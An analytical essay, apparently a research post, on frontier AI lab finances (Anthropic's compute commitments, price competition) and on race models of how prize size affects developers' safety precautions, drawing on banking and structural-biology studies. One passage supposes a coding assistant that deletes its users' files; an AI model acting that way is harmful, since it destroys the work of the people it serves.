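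Anthropic's first-half accounts show a gross profit of $13.9 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the company's compute spending went to training, research and internal use. The upper limit is about $6.6 billion, because the rest of the compute served paying customers. Gross profit was more than twice either figure, but partner fees, marketing, staff and other costs turned the surplus into a small operating loss.

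Yet earned profit can't explain why Anthropic had so much compute available. If it booked this capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, it placed the orders between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Its gross profit in the first half of 2025 was about $0.14 billion. The orders made sense only if Anthropic expected much larger profits, and it would have needed outside capital to cover them if customers had been slow to arrive.

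OpenAI depended even more heavily on outside capital. Its computing capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI lost money in 2025, but by Epoch AI's central estimate it ended the year with the most compute of five leading labs, equivalent to 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The error ranges overlap, but a lab evidently didn't need to be profitable to compete for the most compute. OpenAI then committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, almost four times its 2025 revenue.

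Anthropic raised much more in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, according to its pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). About $79.4 billion of this went to the company before fees, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold. Observer reported that Anthropic also planned to sell $26 billion of shares separately to business partners. The company's proceeds from the public offering alone were more than eight times the $9.4 billion it had used up by June, which suggests that it raised the money mainly for future expenses.

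Of the three sources, expected profit seems to set the limit on spending for training runs. Investors supply capital because they expect profits, and Amodei decides how much compute to order by estimating future demand. Earned revenue matters partly because it is evidence for those expectations. Amodei told Patel that labs that served no customers could not raise money or make compute deals for the following year.

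Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 is consistent with this. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June, while its revenue was growing far faster than its suppliers could add capacity. But it was also raising large sums from investors in those months, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from better prospects and how much from having more cash.

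### Would more money buy more compute?

Sometimes the chips or power for a larger training run aren't available. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", and it told investors that growth in demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports that the risks Anthropic listed include chip shortages and delays in connecting data centres to the power grid because of permits, lawsuits and supply problems. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had not ordered $10 trillion of compute for 2027 partly because nobody could produce that much. He estimated the industry's new capacity for 2026 at 10 to 15 gigawatts, growing roughly threefold a year.

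A single lab has more room to expand its computing capacity than the industry as a whole, because it can outbid other users. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that frontier labs together did not use most of it. A lab can even rent capacity from a rival. SpaceX owns a frontier lab, SpaceXAI, but rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

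How far extra money helps a lab therefore depends on how soon it needs the computing capacity. Over the next three months, capacity is almost fixed, and a lab that wants more has to pay high short-term prices, as Anthropic did. Over two years, a large enough order can persuade suppliers to build a new data centre, and the limit becomes how much the lab is willing to commit to spending. If all the labs order more at once, some of their money will go to higher prices until chip production and power supplies catch up.

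### The $900 billion of compute commitments

Observer reported that by 10 November 2026 Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The payments run until 2045, and $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027.

Some reports give lower totals, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts. In September, Reuters reported a count of $518 billion from a confidential draft, and Muppidi and Hirsch cite a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion from the October prospectus. Anthropic may also end up paying more than the $900.9 billion. In its 2 November filing, the company estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under agreements with no fixed dollar commitment, which it left out of its total, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

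Many of the contracts are "take-or-pay", which means the buyer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the service. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion under its Amazon agreement by April 2036. If it used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by then, it would still owe the remaining $30 billion.

The main agreements in the October prospectus, as Tom's Hardware compiled them, differ in how easily Anthropic can leave:

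| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn in rent | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5bn | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
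| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | To May 2033 | Only for a serious unfixed breach, or for capacity Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets; Nscale bills only for capacity that it delivers and Anthropic accepts |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Partly; either side can end $34.9bn of it if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time |
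| Google and other providers of Google-designed chips | $125–150bn (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated; payments depend on available capacity and other conditions |

The SpaceXAI agreement is the most flexible of the large ones. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month, so after the initial periods Anthropic could leave by paying roughly $9 billion over the notice period. The Broadcom, Google and Amazon agreements total at least $385 billion and have no such exit. CNA reported that about 80 percent of the earlier $518 billion total was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The contracts have changed since, so that percentage may not hold for the larger total.

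Anthropic can afford the first year of its commitments. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). That is about twice what falls due by September 2027. But even with the company's share of the proceeds from the public offering, that money would cover only about a quarter of the full $900.9 billion in commitments, so the rest has to come from future customers or investors.

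Anthropic's revenue would need to grow a lot to pay for its compute deals. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest would cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. If compute spending stayed at 58 percent of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $178 billion of revenue a year to cover that cost, 2.6 times its third-quarter pace. Understanding AI concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for Anthropic to recoup its spending.

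Anthropic's customers have not made matching commitments to keep buying from it. Most of its revenue comes from usage-based sales, and five customers accounted for roughly a quarter of total revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so revenue could fall much faster than its bills. Weak sales could also make some of its financing more expensive. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments, and the interest rate on those notes rises from 9 percent to 13 percent if Anthropic fails to meet agreed revenue conditions.

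A lab with commitments like these saves very little by training less, because it has to pay for the machines anyway. In Amodei's weak year, for example, the lab loses $10 billion and has $70 billion of compute for training. Disappointing sales could therefore lead to larger training runs, but only as long as the lab had cash to pay its suppliers, and a lab that could resell its spare capacity might do that instead. Even so, a fall in AI profits wouldn't necessarily slow the race right away.

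### How much of the compute reaches a final training run?

Labs divide their compute between research and development on one side and inference on the other. The available figures mix press reports, estimates and company accounts:

| Lab and period | Research and development | Inference | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5bn (74%) | About $1.8bn (26%) | Epoch AI, from press reports |
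| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn (60%) | $2.7bn (40%) | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9bn (66%), including internal use | At most $2.4bn (27%), excluding free use | Tom's Hardware, from company accounts |

Epoch AI cautions that the 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so they rely on projections for the last quarter. The two parts of Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic add up to $6.8 billion, fairly close to the $7.3 billion in total compute spending that Anthropic later disclosed for the year.

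The share of Anthropic's compute that went to research did not shrink as its sales grew. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue grew 14-fold, while the minimum estimate of spending on training, research and internal use rose from $1.2 billion to $5.9 billion. The cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold, so Anthropic could sell far more and still use most of its compute for research.

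Only a small part of research compute spending goes to the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. For two smaller Chinese developers, they compared research spending in stock-market filings with the estimated cost of training each released model, and found shares of 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax.

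Three companies are a small sample, and the error ranges are wide. Without MiniMax's video models, for instance, the final run's share of its spending would fall to about 12 percent. The figures measure dollars, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so the final run's share of the actual calculations is probably higher. But if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival that can learn this from the leader may build a similar model for a fraction of the cost, leaving the leader less time to earn its money back.

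An extra dollar of profit may therefore pay for more experiments without making the next run any larger. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. A larger run would have taken longer, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably decided against it because of strong market pressure. Competition seems to have led to a smaller training run and an earlier release here. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once the company had worked out how to scale up the later stages of training.

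## Does a bigger commercial prize make developers race faster and take more risk?

A bigger prize gives developers a reason to spend more and draws more of them into the race. Its effect on caution is less certain. In the best-known model of an AI race, developers cut corners when the gap between winning and losing is large relative to the harm a disaster would do them. A prize can grow without widening that gap. The best measurements come from outside AI. American banks took more risk as competition reduced their future profits, and biologists did less careful work on the discoveries that promised the most scientific credit.

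### How a larger prize raises spending

Economists often model a race as a contest in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Suppose two equal firms compete for a prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing. If both spend 25, each has an even chance of winning and an expected profit of 25. Neither can do better by changing its own spending. If one firm spent 36 while the other still spent 25, it would win 59 percent of the time, but its expected profit would fall to 23. Cutting its spending to 16 would also lower its expected profit to 23.

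When *n* equal firms compete for a prize *V*, each spends *V(n – 1)/n²*:

| Firms | Prize | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 100 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 200 | 37.5 | 150 | 12.5 |

Doubling the prize doubles spending. Going from two firms to four raises total spending by half, although each firm spends less and expects a quarter as much profit.

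The prize also affects how many firms take part. If it costs 4 just to enter, five firms can break even in a contest for a prize of 100. With a prize of 400, ten firms can break even, and total spending on the contest rises from 80 to 360. Quadrupling the prize therefore doubles the number of firms and multiplies their total spending by 4.5, provided they can raise the money.

None of this shows whether the firms become less careful, because they choose only how much to spend, and the money could go to safety tests as easily as to chips. But the contest does show that the loser's reward affects how much they spend. If the winner earns 100 and the loser earns 60, two firms are competing for the difference of 40, and each spends 10 instead of the 25 it would spend if the loser earned nothing.

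### A race in which safety costs speed

A model can show how much care firms take only if it lets them trade care for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins.

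Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, for a score of 0.1 (capability minus safety level). A rival with a capability of only 0.7 chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins with a score of 0.2. Because the winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works safely, there is then a 50 percent chance of disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins safely, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Losing a market to a rival has the same effect on the payoffs as hating that rival.

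Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level, *s*, by a small amount, *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ. Winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. The team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *d*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when there are two of them and 0.25 when there are four.

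Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |

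Lower enmity makes the race safer. A higher µ does too, because skill then matters more and teams gain less by skipping precautions. With two teams and an enmity of 1, raising µ to 2 lowers the three probabilities to 0, 33 and 42 percent.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, except when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak in a larger field. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 3.1 percent with four.

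The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approaches would work. By 2026, labs could try out one another's released models, so the race looked more like the case in which every team knows every team's capability. In that case the leader always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. At *e* = 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.2. By this reasoning, the small gap between frontier models makes the race more dangerous.

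### The size of the prize and the gap between winning and losing

Suppose AI becomes ten times as valuable to both winners and losers. A team's payoff is now 10 if it wins safely, 10(1 – *e*) if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. No team changes its behaviour, because everything it could gain or lose has grown by the same factor.

Extra money for the winner alone, by contrast, has exactly the same effect as more enmity. If the winner gets an additional *v*, the payoffs are 1 + *v*, 1 – *e* and 0. Dividing all three by 1 + *v* doesn't change anyone's behaviour either, and it gives the payoffs of the original game with enmity of (*e* + *v*)/(1 + *v*). The table starts from mild enmity of 0.2 and assumes four teams that don't know any team's capability, with µ equal to 1.

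| Extra prize for the winner | Equivalent enmity | Safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 9 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 73% |

The first increases in the prize add most of the risk. An extra prize of 1 raises the probability of disaster to 58 percent, and no prize, however large, can raise it above 75 percent. Teams that start with an enmity of 1 don't react to the extra prize, because they already treat losing as the worst possible outcome.

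For any payoffs *W* (winning), *L* (losing to a safe rival) and *D* (disaster), enmity equals (*W* – *L*)/(*W* – *D*). If winning is worth 100, losing 60 and disaster 0, enmity is 0.4. A boom that adds 100 to the payoffs for both winning and losing cuts enmity to 0.2. So the model can support either fearing AI profits or welcoming them, depending on whether a lab that comes second also does well.

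How much risk a company takes depends heavily on whose losses it counts in a disaster. Suppose a company would earn 100 by winning and 20 by losing. If a disaster would bankrupt it, its shareholders get 0, because they can't lose more than they invested, and enmity is 0.8. If its directors also count 900 of harm to other people, disaster is worth –900 and enmity falls to 0.08. With four teams and µ equal to 1, the company chooses a safety level of 0.31 if it counts only shareholders' losses and complete safety if it also counts the harm to others. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. That permits them to count harm to others, but doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

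The way labs pay their suppliers can also change the relative gap between winning and losing. Suppose winning is again worth 100 and losing 60. If suppliers take 40 percent of whatever a lab earns, the payoffs become 60 and 36, and enmity stays at 0.4. If suppliers instead charge a fixed 40, the payoffs become 60 and 20, and enmity rises to 0.67. For four teams that know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', with µ equal to 1, the increase in enmity raises the probability of disaster from 38 to 63 percent. Take-or-pay contracts like Anthropic's resemble the fixed charge, because a lab owes the money even if its models fall behind. This is an inference from the model and has not yet been tested against data.

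### Do customers reward safety?

In the model, every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in the forum thread *AI arms race* proposed adding a government regulator to the model, and objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. This objection holds for failures that customers notice. A coding assistant that deletes its users' files will lose sales, so a lab gains nothing by skipping the work that prevents this.

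Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, examined when this commercial pressure is enough to make developers invest in safety. Markets reward safety if customers want it and can tell which products are safe, but they reward it too little if customers can't tell or if the harm falls on people who aren't part of the sale. For example, an insurance company can see whether the coding assistant it buys writes faulty software, but it has much less reason to find out whether the same model would help a criminal attack a hospital.

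A larger prize could therefore make AI products more reliable in everyday use but leave less time for work on rarer, more serious dangers. Askell and colleagues argue that competition could lead companies to underinvest in such work, which they treat as a problem of cooperation. Two of their conditions for successful cooperation are that companies gain more when they all act responsibly, and that a company gains less from cutting corners when others don't. The second condition amounts to a smaller gap between winning and losing.

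### When profits make a firm cautious

Future profits can also make a firm more careful, because it loses them if it fails. Suppose a bank can either earn a safe 10 this year or take a gamble that pays 20 with 80 percent probability and otherwise destroys the bank. If its future profits are worth 50, the safe choice is worth 60 and the gamble 56 (80 percent of 70). If they are worth only 10, the safe choice is worth 20 and the gamble 24. The bank prefers to gamble whenever its future profits are worth less than 30.

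Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why major problems at American banks began only in the early 1980s. Banks had always had a reason to gamble, because they paid a fixed rate for deposit insurance whatever risks they took. Keeley hypothesized that growing competition had reduced the value of banks' charters, their permission to operate, and that banks responded by making riskier investments and holding less capital to absorb losses.

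Keeley tested this in a 1988 working paper, using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He found that risk rose as charter values fell, which supported his argument. Banks with less capital also paid higher interest on large deposits, which insurance did not fully cover, so the depositors seem to have noticed the risk.

Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, repeated the exercise for 1986 to 1994. They defined franchise value as what a firm's expected future profits are worth today, and noted that it can come from efficiency and good lending relationships as well as from protection against competitors. They found that banks with high franchise value held more capital and had less risky portfolios.

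Neither study is an experiment, so the banks' value may not be what made them safe. Good managers might have caused both. Still, the studies found the same pattern in different periods, and it is the best evidence that a profitable AI developer might behave more cautiously than a struggling one.

This argument depends on expected profits, so a lab can have a lot to lose before it makes a profit. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force*, banks' financial statements leave out franchise value. AI labs' statements leave it out too. In February 2026, before Anthropic had made an operating profit in any quarter, investors valued the company at $380 billion, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026). A serious accident could have wiped out much of that value.

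But a lab that delays a model may lose its customers to a rival, while a bank that turns down a risky loan keeps its charter. Suppose the cautious choice in the bank example also carried a 30 percent chance of losing all future profits because a rival gets ahead. Caution would then be worth 10 plus 70 percent of future profits, and the gamble would be worth 16 plus 80 percent of them. The gamble would be better at every level of future profits, and its advantage would grow as they rise, from 7 when they are worth 10 to 16 when they are worth 100.

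Greater expected profits therefore encourage caution only if recklessness is more likely than caution to destroy them. For the banks Keeley studied, that was probably true. For an AI lab, the answer depends on how quickly rivals catch up, how loyal customers are and how likely the lab thinks a disaster is. A company also can't lose more than its own value, while the public could lose far more.

### Biologists who raced to publish

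Scientists get more credit for publishing first, and they can often publish sooner by working less carefully. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how scientists handle this tradeoff between speed and quality in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which calculates or checks scores for how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data, so a hurried team can't hide poor work.

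Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential, meaning how many citations its structure was likely to attract, using only facts researchers could have known in advance. Teams were 60 percent more likely to race each other on a protein at the 90th percentile of potential than on one at the 10th. Researchers also finished work on the high-potential proteins more quickly, and the results were worse.

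Hill and Stein tested whether quality fell because important proteins are harder to work on. When they adjusted for the size of the structures, the estimated effect on quality shrank by only 10 percent. They also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map as many proteins as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. Difficulty should have lowered these groups' quality just as much, but their quality fell much less steeply as potential rose. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition.

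| Comparison | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-potential and low-potential proteins, university and industry labs | About 2.5 months faster (11%) | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same comparison, after subtracting the pattern in structural genomics groups | Over 4 months faster (20%) | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and non-human proteins (human ones are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race) | About 2 months faster | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
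| Survey of 309 structural biologists: rival likely or unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks |

If quality scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.4 standard deviations would move a typical structure from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. Hill and Stein regard 0.4 as conservative, because the structural genomics groups may also care a little about publishing first.

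The survey assigned its scenarios at random, so it tests cause and effect more directly, though only about a tenth of the biologists contacted completed it. Respondents expected to cut their working time by about a third when a rival was likely, but said they would drop very few checks. They may have planned to save time elsewhere, or been reluctant to say that they skip checks. Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers in other fields, including immunology, optics and social psychology, and almost every group reported working faster and planning fewer checks when a rival was likely.

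These findings can be reconciled with Keeley's, even though banks with valuable prospects were careful and scientists with valuable prospects rushed. The banks already had their profits and could keep them by staying safe, whereas the scientists had to be first to get most of theirs. A leading AI lab is in both positions, because it has an existing business that an accident could ruin and is competing for a much larger one.

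Hill and Stein's theory also agrees with the arithmetic of the AI race model. In their equations, a more important protein raises the rewards for first and second place by the same proportion, so it makes scientists hurry only indirectly, by attracting rivals. If the same holds in AI, a larger market could lead labs to take less care mainly by bringing in more competitors, and barriers to entry, such as the cost of compute, would weaken the effect.

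Even a partial penalty for losing can make people rush. In Hill and Stein (2025), *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the teams that lost a race received 21 percent fewer citations, and the risk of that loss was apparently enough to make researchers hurry. Publishing a slightly lower-quality protein structure probably hurt a team even less than losing the race.

Hill and Stein give three conditions for their result to hold in another field: researchers must agree in advance on which projects are valuable, losing must carry a real penalty, and more time must produce better work. AI labs seem to meet the first, since several are building coding assistants and other agents for the same business customers. They probably meet the second if a model earns most of its money before rivals catch up, which fits Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5's early release.

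The third condition holds for some safety work. An extra month lets a lab run more tests and fix more of the faults it finds. But if making a very capable model safe requires a scientific breakthrough, an extra month might achieve nothing.

The study also measured ordinary quality, which other scientists could check and improve. Later teams produced better versions of many rushed structures and closed about three quarters of the quality gap, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Labs can similarly correct many faults in AI models by updating them, but an update can't undo the kind of disaster Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

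Citations are also a different reward from money. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where scholars recommend new academic work, lawyers have long worried that patents have a similar effect, because inventors may not bother to refine their inventions if the first to file wins. The review adds that researchers have found it hard to measure whether this happens. This gap in the evidence is unfortunate because patents are closer to the AI business than protein structures are.

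### What Anthropic says about the pressure

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible." Amodei said he thinks Anthropic makes this harder for itself by doing more safety work than other companies. He had previously said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company."

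In terms of the race model, Amodei was saying that losing is worth almost nothing to Anthropic, so enmity would be close to 1 for a company that counted only its own profits. His comments are evidence of how a chief executive sees the race, but they don't show that Anthropic skipped any particular precaution. They also suit him in some ways, since a company that has no choice about racing can't easily be blamed for it.

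Anthropic was much richer by the time it filed its prospectus in October 2026, yet it seems to have described a similar threat. According to thezvi, the prospectus presents recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, meaning that AI does the research to produce better AI, which then does the next round. thezvi adds that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

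That is thezvi's paraphrase, and the exact wording matters. "We will lose" would mean that a lab without automated research has no future, while "we could fall behind" would leave room for a profitable runner-up, and so for a smaller gap between winning and losing. Companies writing a prospectus also have a legal incentive to warn investors of anything that could go wrong, and a commercial incentive to seem ambitious. thezvi thinks that Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

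If labs believe that automated research will decide the race, that belief could make them less careful even if it is false. A lab that falls behind can ordinarily hope to catch up when it releases its next model. That hope may disappear if the leader's AI keeps improving itself, which would make second place worth much less. Judging by the race model, the pressure would be worst while several labs were still close together.

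## Would AI labs run out of money if applications or incumbents kept the profits?

Some independent labs would run out of money unless investors kept covering their losses. But the race would probably continue without them, because the companies that took the profits could train frontier models themselves or invest in the labs that buy from them. A general loss of confidence in AI is more likely to reduce total spending than a shift in who keeps the profits. Investors had such doubts in autumn 2026, and OpenAI found it harder to raise money, but in late November analysts still expected the largest cloud companies to spend more in 2027.

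### How a lab runs short

Suppose a lab has revenue of 40. It spends 20 on serving customers and 15 on training, which leaves 5. If the company that controls distribution to those customers takes 30 percent of revenue, or 12, the lab loses 7. The lab could give up at most 12.5 percent of its revenue without making a loss.

The lab has four ways to deal with the shortage. It can raise 7 from investors every year, cut training from 15 to 8, sell itself to a company with other income, or specialise in something cheaper than general frontier models. Training less may not work for long. If the lab's models fall behind and it loses a fifth of its customers, its revenue drops to 32. After paying the distributor 9.6 and spending 16 on serving customers, it has 6.4 left, which is less than the reduced training budget of 8.

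Anthropic pays a cut of this kind when Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude. These sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic's fees to sales partners, including these three companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. That increase alone equals about 17 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the half-year. If the three companies received all of it, it equals about 35 percent of Anthropic's sales through them.

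A 17 percent cut would have made the invented lab lose money. Anthropic still came close to breaking even because it spent only about 15 percent of its revenue on serving customers, compared with 50 percent for the invented lab. The clouds probably also brought in customers that Anthropic would not have won alone, so it could not have kept the whole $2.7 billion by selling directly. However, Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and could favour their own models, Hindustan Times reported.

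### Price competition without a powerful distributor

A lab can run just as short of money if competition forces it to cut its prices. In the table, the lab does the same amount of work for customers in every column.

| | At the start | Distributor takes 30% | Prices fall 30% | Prices fall 30% and serving costs halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 40 | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| Distributor's cut | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
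| Cost of serving customers | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Training | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Left over | 5 | –7 | –7 | 3 |

Customers keep the 12 that the distributor would have taken. Lower prices may also attract more customers, but if serving costs don't fall, the lab has to sell 88 percent more just to pay for training. Cheaper computing can close that gap, as the last column shows, unless the lab's rivals get the same savings and cut their prices again.

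Open-weight models make such price cuts more likely. Any cloud company can download one and sell access to it without paying for its training. If serving these customers costs 20, the cloud company can charge 22 and make a profit, while the lab needs 35 to cover serving and training. The lab can charge more than the cloud company only if customers think its model is worth the difference.

Gupta (August 2026) wrote in *AI's Three-Body Problem* that many leading application firms were working harder to build on open-weight models, to lower their costs and gain more control. He thought Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 were at or near the frontier on several important benchmarks, at a fraction of the price. He also expected competition to push frontier prices down. Gupta has a financial interest in both sides, because DST Global, the investment firm he co-founded, owns stakes in application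 firms and in xAI.

By November, some investors believed that a price war had started. Dan Niles, a fund manager, blamed a price war between Anthropic and OpenAI for their combined losses, which he said had grown from $7.9 billion in the second quarter to about $8.4 billion in the third, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026). But he also said their combined revenue grew by 48 percent in the same quarter. On those figures, their losses per dollar of revenue fell by more than 25 percent.

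The Business Times' *Wall Street asks what can save AI trade after Anthropic wipeout* reported that Anna Wong of Bloomberg Economics saw weakening pricing power in Anthropic's accounts. By this she meant that leading labs struggle to charge enough to justify their spending, even with strong demand. Anthropic had mainly blamed its third-quarter loss on expensive short-term compute and donation charges. Price pressure is plausible, but the totals in Anthropic's accounts don't separate it from the cost of rapid expansion.

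### Labs that sold their talent or specialised

Three well-funded American labs left the frontier race in 2024. Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. In March 2024 it released a model that it said came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. The rest of Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses.

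Amazon made a similar deal that June with Adept, which was developing AI agents. Adept said its original plan would have required it to focus heavily on raising money for its models. In August, Google hired the founders of Character.AI, a popular service for talking to invented characters, and licensed its technology for a reported $2.7 billion. Character.AI said it would make more use of other companies' models because many more were now available.

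These labs had little or no profit for a powerful distributor to take, but they show what a lab may do when it can't easily pay for its next model. They also show that a lab's researchers can stay in the race after the lab leaves it. Suleyman went on to run Microsoft's consumer AI division, and Noam Shazeer, one of Character.AI's founders, became a technical leader of Google's Gemini.

Mistral, a French lab, has stayed independent by specialising. It publishes many open-weight models and sells to European companies and governments that want control over where their AI runs. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. That was less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute spending a year later. A lab on Mistral's budget can build useful models and serve customers who value its independence, but it can't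 match the leaders' spending.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that middle powers jointly fund an open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier, which they consider sensible and affordable. They doubt that these countries could reach the frontier itself, since even Meta and xAI, with almost unlimited resources, have struggled to keep up. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, but Elon Musk ran both companies, so the sale is weak evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid.

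### Incumbents can pay for training themselves

A company that takes a lab's profits may also run a frontier lab of its own. If Google's advertising business earned 100 and its model division lost 7, Google could cover the loss and still have 93. Meta can also cover such losses, and neither company needs customers to pay for a model directly, because a better model may raise advertising revenue. These rivals could therefore still afford to train models if the independent labs lost revenue.

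Some companies give models away because they earn money from something else. Nvidia publishes open-weight models called Nemotron and sells the chips that run such models. If Nvidia makes a gross profit of 75 cents on each dollar of chips, a free model pays for itself once it leads customers to buy $20 of additional chips for every $15 it cost to train. Meta gave away its Llama models for a related reason. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business.

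Free models lower the prices that independent labs can charge. Companies that fund free models with profits from other products can therefore leave some labs short of money while keeping the race going.

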